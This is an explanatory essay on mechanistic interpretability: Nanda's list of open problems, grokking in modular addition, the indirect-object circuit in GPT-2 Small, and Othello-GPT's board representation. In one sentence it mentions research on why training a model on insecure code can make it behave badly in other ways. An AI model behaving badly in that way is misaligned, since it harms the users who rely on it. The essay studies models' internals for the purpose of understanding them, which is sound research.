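Problem 3.8 is "5-digit addition/subtraction", which Nanda rated B. He states the question more fully in his introduction, asking how a one-layer transformer adds five-digit numbers and whether its method is related to the one he had found in a network trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. He had also noticed that the model learned each digit of the answer in a separate jump, and he listed this as another problem.

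In a short early paper, *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, Philip Quirke proposed a hypothesis about the model's internal structure and ways to test it. He and Fazl Barez then worked out most of the algorithm in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023). The model writes its answer from left to right, so it can't start with the units and carry, as people do on paper. Instead it works out each digit separately, using three attention heads. For the thousands digit:

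- One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry.
- Another checks whether the hundreds digits add up to 10 or more, which produces a carry, or to exactly 9, which would pass one on.
- The last checks whether the tens digits produce a carry.

The MLP then combines the heads' results. The first head has 10 possible results, the second has 3 and the last has 2, so the MLP has to handle 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez tested the heads by replacing each one's output with its average. On questions without carries, doing this to the head that adds the digits raised the model's error score from 0.05 to 3.7, but doing it to either of the others raised it only to 0.08. They believed that the MLP had memorized all 60 combinations, but they did not test this.

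The researchers also used their account to predict a failure. The model uses only the two columns to the right, so it should struggle when a carry has to travel further. In 445 + 555, for example, a carry from the units must pass through the tens and hundreds to reach the thousands. The model did badly on such sums. Correctly predicting a rare failure is better evidence for the account than explaining results the researchers had already seen.

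Each of the project's experiments took only a few minutes on a single modest GPU. Quirke and Barez presented the paper in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It did not cover subtraction, the other half of problem 3.8. For a follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), researchers trained 46 models with two or three layers on addition, subtraction or both, using more examples with long chains of carries. Many of the models got over 99.999% of answers right.

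It isn't clear how much credit the list deserves, because Quirke and Barez could have found the problem elsewhere. They cite Nanda's earlier research on the same task but not the list, and they thank the organizer of an interpretability hackathon. Nanda had also condensed his advice for beginners into a *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for a hackathon run by Apart Research, where Quirke and Barez both had positions.

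### How many problems did people solve?

Jay Bailey, a reader who wanted to sort the problems by difficulty, put them into the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. It has a column for finished work and another where people can say what they are working on, so that they can find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. Bailey asked them to date their entries so that others could tell how recent each one was.

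The only available count of problems with work listed comes from a Manifold prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). The count rose from 12 in July 2023 to 29 by January 2025. The person who ran the market divided 29 by 200 and settled on 14%, but the 29 came from tables with 339 rows, so the share was about 9%.

Even that figure counts every problem with some work listed, including some that were not solved. One entry links to what a volunteer believed was a partial solution, and another to a paper that "may tackle the problem". The count also misses anyone who solved a problem without telling Bailey, including academics who had never seen the list. It is a poor measure of how many problems people solved, and a worse one of how many they attempted, since beginners have little reason to report an unsuccessful project.

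The spreadsheet is more useful for seeing which problems people chose. Of the first 98, which cover the first three categories and the start of the fourth, 19 have some work listed, including 11 of the 33 problems on algorithmic tasks, 6 of the 38 on circuits in real language models, and none of the 23 on toy language models. Nanda had recommended algorithmic tasks as practice because they have a clear right answer, but warned that they were probably less useful. Beginners seem to have taken the advice. That was reasonable for people who wanted to learn, but much of the listed work was therefore on problems Nanda expected to matter less.

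The list also steered people toward the same work. Nanda chose concrete problems where he thought beginners could make progress most easily, and left out many important but vaguer ones. He told experienced researchers to contact him if they wanted more nuanced advice. Beginners had few other lists to choose from, so his taste could influence much of what they tried.

The spreadsheet also did not always prevent duplication. Someone signed up for problem 3.8 in April 2025, although its entry already linked to an October 2023 explanation of addition. They may have wanted to work on subtraction or to practice. Repeating a solved problem is a good way to learn, and it wastes effort only if the person thinks the result will be new.

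### How the list aged, and what came after it

On July 19, 2024, Nanda added a note to the top of the list saying he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. He noted, for example, that it didn't cover sparse autoencoders, which had become one of the areas that interested him most. He hoped to write a second version one day.

Other entries had become dated because AI models had changed. One was whether GPT-3 could spot the pattern in the texts that activate a neuron, but by 2025 Nanda thought language models were good enough to run simple interpretability investigations themselves. Three others concern a model that the research group CarperAI had not yet released when he wrote them.

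People kept using the list after Nanda's note. The first 98 problems in the spreadsheet have five later sign-ups, the last from May 2025. The spreadsheet's introduction doesn't mention his warning, so someone who started there could easily have missed it.

Apollo Research's interpretability team published its own list of more than 45 project ideas in the same month as Nanda's note. The team had come up with them while deciding what to do next, and had more than it could pursue. Many concerned sparse autoencoders, so the list was much closer to what professionals were working on in 2024. However, it was better suited to people who could already plan a project than to complete beginners.

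*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee Sharkey and 28 co-authors, is a longer successor to Nanda's list and has the same title as the list's filterable version. It appeared in January 2025 and then in a peer-reviewed journal that September. Its authors came from universities, companies and nonprofits, so it reflects a much wider range of views than Nanda's list does. The review covers improvements the methods need, ways to apply them to particular goals, and social and technical challenges that affect the field.

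Sharkey and his co-authors wrote for people deciding what the field should do over several years. A PhD student could use the review to justify a thesis topic, and a funder could use it to find gaps in the research. A beginner with a free weekend would have more trouble using it, because many of its problems are whole research programs. That breadth will probably also keep the review relevant for longer, since the question of how to divide a network into meaningful parts will outlast any particular method for doing it.

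### From a list of problems to a schedule

Nanda opened the list of 200 problems with a getting-started guide, and Nanda and Smith wrote a separate guide to the prerequisites because they thought people wildly overestimated the skills required. The getting-started guide told readers to spend at least a third of their time writing code and gave them ways to check their progress, such as being able to train a small network to recognize handwritten digits and understanding 80% of the solutions in a TransformerLens tutorial. After that, they could extend a paper, read widely, or try a problem from the list. Nanda warned that the list was the least gentle of these routes and suggested picking five favorite problems and trying each for a day or two.

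The guide he published in September 2025 has a stricter schedule. He advises readers to spend at most a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics, and then two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each that they expect to throw away. They should attempt longer research only after that, in sprints of one or two weeks, and drop the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks truly promising. The earlier guide had no overall time limit, though it told people to try another approach if they felt stuck after several weeks.

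Nanda had gained a lot of experience with beginners in the meantime. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he says he has supervised more than 20 papers. The one-month limit seems meant to prevent a mistake he often saw, especially among academics, of spending months reading papers before writing any code. The field also had far more papers than in 2022, which made it easier to spend too long reading.

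Nanda thought his MATS scholars had become strikingly better within about six months, and he attributed much of this to better AI tools. A beginner who can ask a language model to explain a paper or fix broken code needs less preparation before a first experiment. Nanda also no longer expected anyone to reverse-engineer a whole model, and he now encouraged newcomers to study broader questions, such as why training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in other ways.

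The two guides differ most in how they treat choosing a problem. In 2022, Nanda told readers to pick something exciting and not worry about finding the best problem. That gets people started, but someone who takes every question from a list gets no practice in coming up with one. In 2025, he still told beginners to borrow their first ideas, but he treated choosing a problem as a skill they would have to learn later.

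He put it late because feedback is slow. A coding mistake can show up within minutes, but it may take months to find out that a question wasn't worth asking. For people who are ready, he suggests spending an hour writing down at least 20 ideas and then looking for the best ones. He warns that beginners often become confident in their ideas before they can recognize the bad ones.

Nanda thinks people learn this far more quickly with a mentor, who can tell them when a project isn't working and push them to drop it. He considers this advice one of the most valuable things he gives his scholars. It is hard to put in a guide because it depends on the project. In 2022 he was already apologizing to readers that he could mentor only a limited number of them.

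## The modular addition problem

Beginners can start with a research question that others have already answered, which lets them check their work and put off choosing a question of their own. Modular addition is the best-known example. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, usually a prime. For instance, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1, because dividing 8 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

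Researchers train a small network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. The network soon gets every training sum right but does badly on the others, so it has evidently memorized the answers. After thousands more rounds of training, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbs quickly to almost 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump in 2022 and named it grokking.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. The network, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, added numbers modulo 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Test accuracy jumped after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums.

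### How the network adds

The numbers from 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle. Adding *b* to *a* then means starting at *a* and turning through the angle for *b*. Sums above 112 wrap around because 0 follows 112 on the circle.

The network uses several such circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, each number is an angle of *w* = 2π*k*/113 from the next. For each circle, the network does the following:

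1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*. These are the two numbers' coordinates on the circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the coordinates into those of the sum, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. The final matrices give each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

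The network adds up the scores from all its circles and picks the answer with the highest total. Nanda and colleagues called this Fourier multiplication, after the mathematics of splitting a pattern into waves. Of the 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, this network relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The sum 3 + 5 modulo 7 shows why it uses more than one. There are three distinct frequencies, and the score for each answer *c* is the sum of cos(2π*k*(3 + 5 − *c*)/7) over *k* = 1, 2 and 3:

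| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With *k* = 1 alone, the correct answer still has the highest score, but its neighbors 0 and 2 score about 0.62, so a small error could change the result. The other frequencies have different near misses: 4 and 5 for *k* = 2, and 3 and 6 for *k* = 3. When the network adds the columns, the near misses cancel and the correct answer's lead grows from 0.38 to 3.5. In a network that uses five of 56 frequencies, the near misses cancel less completely, but enough for the network to give the correct answer.

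### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. This suggested, but didn't show, that the network used the waves to compute its answers. To test this, they removed parts of the network's output and measured its loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was leftover noise.

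They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each built from waves of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy didn't change.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original analysis found the right waves in the MLP's output but didn't explain how the MLP produced them. A beginner who reads that researchers "fully" reverse-engineered the network could easily miss this gap.

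### What happens during grokking

Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behavior. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the general method improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

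For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, indicating that the network was building the general method even though ordinary test results barely changed. Test results jumped only after that, as the network shed its memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues credit weight decay, which steadily pushes weights toward zero during training and so favors the solution that needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks didn't grok.

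This account explains the effect well, but only in hindsight. The researchers could identify the five frequencies to track only after training the network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues note that progress measures usually have this limitation.

Later work suggests that the general method may start to form even earlier. For *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), researchers trained small networks on data with so many wrong labels that the networks got only 0.40% of answers right. The researchers then read the positions of the waves from the weights and used them to build cleaned-up networks, which got 95.8% right. They concluded that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. However, they built the cleaned-up networks knowing what form the solution should take, so some of the improvement came from that knowledge.

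It is also hard to explain why training produces waves at all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes frequencies competing within each neuron, where their starting sizes and alignment determine which one wins. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such analyses assume part of what needs explaining, because they describe the weights as waves from the outset.

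### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the first major challenge to the idea that networks have one natural way to do modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained networks to add modulo 59. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and found that very similar networks seemed to use another, which they called the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the two input points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the center, so the network can find the answer by identifying that line. This needs only addition and absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute, whereas the Clock has to multiply coordinates.

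The drawback is that two points on opposite sides of the circle average to the center, where all the lines meet. A Pizza network therefore gives the correct answer a lower score for some pairs than for others. Each frequency's score is multiplied by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|, where *p* is the modulus. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the factors are 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90. They lower the correct answer's total from 3 to about 1.75, which is still well above the 0.22 for the highest-scoring wrong answers, 3 and 6.

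Zhong and colleagues could push networks from one algorithm to the other by changing how much the networks could use attention. They found Pizzas in networks whose attention was fixed to treat all positions alike, and Clocks in networks with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in one network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

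Many networks fit neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% passed the researchers' test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these arrangements for later research.

### The dispute over groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine two rearrangements and proposed an algorithm that would work for any finite group. In this algorithm, the network represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with every possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices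 are rotations, which gives Nanda's algorithm.

They found signs of this algorithm in networks trained on seven groups. But networks with the same design and training data learned different sets of matrices when started from different random weights. The researchers concluded that networks share general principles but not exact circuits, so studying one network is not enough.

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and, apart from one trivial case, found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. They concluded that the neurons instead sorted rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized classes such as "all rearrangements that put object 1 in position 5". A typical neuron responds only when the result is outside its class. With 25 classes, one for each pairing of object and position, the network can rule out every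 wrong answer. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well.

Then Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts described real patterns but left out how the neurons worked together. They also used a stricter test, in which a good explanation should let a program prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy faster than by trying every input. Of the 100 networks they tested, their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time on average. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of the networks, although they say their way of turning it into a program may have been too pessimistic.

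They claimed to understand only about half of their networks. They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Such experiments can refute an explanation, but passing them is weaker evidence than it seems. I expect few beginners would learn this from the original modular addition paper, where every test appeared to agree.

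### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) try to unify these findings in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that the networks all use the same abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. In that theorem, each remainder narrows the possible values of a number until only one is left. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

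A prime modulus doesn't split into factors like this, but each frequency can still narrow the answer to a rough class. In the example modulo 7, *k* = 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, *k* = 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, and *k* = 3 gives them to 1, 3 and 6. Only 1 is in all three classes. McCracken and colleagues found this kind of structure in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They also showed that a few frequencies are enough because the number needed to give the correct answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

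This plan is abstract enough for the Clock and the Pizza to be two ways of carrying it out. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two differ. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, the inputs for a single frequency formed the same filled disc, which is what averaging would produce. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

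The two papers share most of their authors, so neither independently confirms the other. The second is also consistent with much of Nanda's account, because his team's best evidence concerned the MLP's outputs rather than its inputs. Not all other researchers have adopted the new view. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes Nanda's network as a well-understood example of the Clock.

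### What a beginner learns from it

Modular addition is a good practice problem for beginners because they can check almost everything. The correct output is known for every input, and all 12,769 inputs fit in one table. The network is small enough to examine every weight, and the wave patterns in it are easy to spot once someone knows to look for them.

The problem has also led newcomers to original research. Chughtai led his project at MATS under Nanda's supervision, and Wu and colleagues did part of theirs in the program. Their disagreements are useful for teaching because they show that knowing the right answers to a task doesn't reveal how a network computes them.

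Stander and colleagues found the work challenging even though their network was small, they had a complete set of inputs, and the task had a well-developed mathematical theory. Language models offer few of these advantages. A ten-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possible versions, too many to test, and no comparable theory describes how a model should continue an ordinary sentence.

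Neurons in language models are also harder to interpret. Most neurons in Nanda's network responded to a single frequency, whereas a language model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures applied only to this task. Beginners who move on to a language model also have to choose a behavior narrow enough to study and write prompts that isolate it, and modular addition gives them no practice in either.

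## Indirect object identification and the Othello-playing model

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a narrow behavior that beginners can study in a real language model. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". People who work on IOI mostly practice tracing what caused an output. Another popular problem uses Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. People study it to practice reading what a network represents internally before it produces an output.

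### A sentence with two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out much of how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the correct indirect object. Most of the team was at Redwood Research. They chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one left. They could then look for the parts of the model that carried out each step.

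"Interpretability in the Wild" generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Every name was a single token, so swapping names never changed the positions of the other words.

The main measure was the *logit difference*, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because other words can also follow, as in "gave a drink to the cashier". The logit difference compares only the two names, so those other words don't affect it.

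### Tracing the answer back

The researchers started at the output and worked backward. First they wanted to find the heads that raise the score for "Mary" directly. Ordinary activation patching also picks up heads that only pass information to later heads, so they developed a more selective version called path patching. To test one head, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on the original sentence and saved every head's output.
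2. They ran it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Emma gave a drink to", and saved the outputs again. No name repeats here, so the sentence doesn't single out an answer.
3. They went back to the original sentence and replaced the head's output at the final word with its output from step 2. They held all the other heads at their original outputs, so that no later head could react to the change.
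4. They measured how much the logit difference changed.

The researchers repeated the test for all 144 heads, averaging each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Replacing the output of any of three heads near the end of the network sharply lowered the logit difference. Replacing the output of either of two other heads raised it, so those heads normally push the model away from the right answer.

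This experiment identified important heads but not what they did. Wang and colleagues found that the three helpful heads attended most to "Mary". They also tested whether these heads would copy any name they attended to. In over 95% of cases, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in a head's output, compared with under 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues therefore called these heads name mover heads.

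Next they used path patching to find the heads that determine where the name movers look, and then the heads that those depend on. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to find where "John" appeared before |
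| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", look directly for the first one |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", steer the name movers away from "John" (the S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name repeats and where it first appeared. The researchers tested these separately by patching in outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the name information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position information lowered it to −0.99, meaning the model preferred "John". The model therefore relies more on where the repeated name was than on what it was, which one would not expect from the three-step procedure.

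More surprisingly, when the team removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over their job. The researchers suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Beginners can learn from this result that a part can matter even if removing it changes little.

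### Three criteria for a circuit

To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, then measured how well the model still performed. This erases information about which name repeats but keeps whatever is the same in all the sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next.

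They then judged the circuit by three criteria:

- *Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit performs like the full model. Its logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%.
- *Completeness* asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. If it does, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally.
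- *Minimality* asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. A head passes if removing it makes a difference at least when certain other heads are already gone.

Completeness matters because a model can contain backups. If it had two copies of the same circuit, a researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score but miss half the mechanism.

The circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. It did well on the completeness test when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference.

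They also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but it did much worse on the easier completeness tests. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to look for the other 13 heads.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which the researchers kept running throughout. The model could still do the task when they removed any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. The 26 heads therefore can't do the task alone, and the researchers don't explain what the MLPs contribute.

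### Changing the prompts

If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the two people are introduced and before John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. To check that the errors weren't caused simply by adding a sentence, they also tried a version that mentioned John instead, and the error rate was 0.4%.

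The circuit had therefore helped the researchers predict a failure, although they conceded that someone could have found these examples without it. They also noticed the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They didn't analyze that case, so it is unclear how much of the original account still holds on these prompts.

In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 Medium, a small set of heads again had most of the direct effect on the answer. Some of these heads didn't attend to either name, which is another reason for caution.

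The circuit's scores varied even among the original templates. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the circuit scored consistently higher when John's name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") than when Mary's did. Scores also varied widely between individual sentences, so the circuit matched the full model on average but not in many individual cases. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

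### Changing the test

Miller and colleagues' main question was how far the 87% depended on the way Wang and colleagues had removed the other heads. Miller's team compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two had used exactly the same method. They then varied the method on the IOI circuit:

- *Heads or connections.* Wang and colleagues described a circuit of connections between heads, but tested it by removing whole heads. Removing connections instead gave substantially higher scores.
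- *Replacement values.* Replacing a head's output with one from a single other sentence gave lower scores than using an average, though the difference was statistically significant only when they removed whole heads.
- *Positions.* The original circuit specifies the word at which each head does its job. Scores were lower when the researchers ignored this and removed or kept each head at every word.

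Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others scored below 0%, meaning that it favored the wrong name. The version that best matched Wang's description, with connections at specific words, had a median well above 100%. Miller and colleagues thought such results would have made the original team much less confident in its circuit.

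Even the order of the arithmetic affects the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead.

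Some of these choices have a right answer, while others depend on the question. For example, a circuit made of connections should be tested by removing connections. But the choice between averages and zeros depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Replacing outputs with averages preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing them with zeros destroys that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever causes the model to produce a name. Miller and colleagues consider the method of removal part of the definition of the task.

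This makes the 87% a less reliable measure of how much of the behavior the circuit explains. It affects the account of individual heads less, because the evidence that the name movers copy names came from separate tests.

IOI remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it because success is easy to score and researchers can compare results with a known circuit. That study reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 Small, far below Wang's 99.3%. The two figures may measure different things, because a model can rank the right name above the wrong one and still rank another word first.

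The task is now so well known that AI models can describe the circuit behind it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 explained the main groups of heads but wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to discover the IOI circuit may therefore only be recalling it.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. One move can flip discs far away, so working out the board from a list of moves is hard.

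For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They gave it only lists of squares, such as "F5 D6 C5", without the rules or a board, and trained it to predict the next square. The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time.

To check that the network hadn't simply memorized games, the researchers trained another on data that excluded games opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%. They then tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations.

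Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of board squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which had a small hidden layer, misclassified as few as 1.7%. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes misclassified about 26%, so their accuracy on the trained network depended on what it had learned.

To test whether the network used the information the probes decoded, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. If the network did use this information, it should now predict the moves that were legal on the edited board.

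The researchers counted an error for each illegal move among the network's top predictions and each legal move missing from them. Measured against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The average also fell, from 2.59 to 0.06, for boards that could never occur in a real game. This was strong evidence that the network used the information, since it could hardly have memorized moves for such boards.

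### "Mine" and "yours"

Neel Nanda found these results convincing but thought the methods were suspiciously powerful. In the extreme case, a large network used as a "probe" could compute the board from scratch, given the list of moves. He expected networks to represent features as directions in their activations, which a linear probe should be able to find.

Nanda used the model Li's team had released and got his main results in a weekend, or about 20 hours, as he reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. While looking for neurons he could interpret, he noticed some that fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colors on even-numbered ones. The network was tracking which discs belonged to the player about to move, rather than which were black or white.

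The original linear probes failed because they looked for black and white discs, while the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours". If the network writes +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black disc that stays in place is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, so no fixed direction represents "black". Recovering the color requires combining the square's value with whose turn it is, which a nonlinear probe can do but a linear probe can't. A linear probe works well once the researcher changes the labels to "mine" and "yours".

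Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested the idea more thoroughly in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Linear probes reached 75.0% accuracy and nonlinear probes reached 98.7% when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty". Linear probes reached 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty".

Editing the board also became simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations at each layer. Over 1,000 cases, this left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the 0.12 from the original method.

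According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing its answer from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one. Because Olah made his prediction before the result was known, the result is stronger evidence for linear representations than it would be if someone had proposed the explanation afterward. But it comes from one small network in a simple, artificial setting, and Nanda warned that generalizing to language models was speculative.

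### One board model or many local rules?

A person would follow Othello by updating the board after each move. A transformer with eight layers can't do this for a game of up to 60 moves, because it has only eight sequential steps. It has to combine information from many moves at once, and the probes don't show how.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network identifies empty squares, which is an easy part of the problem. A square stays occupied once someone plays on it, so the network only has to track which moves have been made. Attention heads in the first layer pass this information forward, and a probe applied after them can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. The network needs more layers to compute who owns each disc.

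The researchers also found signs that the network didn't always need the full board state to predict legal moves. From about halfway through the game, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read every square correctly. The researchers suggested that simpler cues might be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. However, editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so the network was still using that representation.

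In the summer of 2024, scholars in Nanda's part of MATS looked at individual neurons and found many that followed narrow rules. One neuron, roughly speaking, marked B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone had just played A4 and there were discs on B4 and C4. The rule didn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and when it was wrong, later layers corrected the result. The scholars' best guess was that the network combined many such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned one compact method.

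In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree for each neuron, which used a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how strongly the neuron would fire. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

They then chose a pattern that made a certain move legal, such as a particular diagonal, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched it. On average, the move's probability fell by 0.057 when that pattern made the move legal and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. With squares near the center excluded, switching off the neurons almost eliminated the move in 7.7% of the positions with the chosen pattern and 0.76% of the others. It did not eliminate the move in most positions, so the network must have other ways to recognize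 it. Singh and colleagues also point to work from 2025 on "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow local rules.

The local rules don't refute the board model, because many of them write to the representation that the probes read, and others use it to choose moves. The evidence counts more against the idea that the network learned Othello the way a person would describe it, with one rule that applies everywhere on the board.

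Later studies have supported the finding that Othello-playing models represent the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found this representation in models of different depths and showed that editing it at certain layers could change their moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the tests to a range of other language models.

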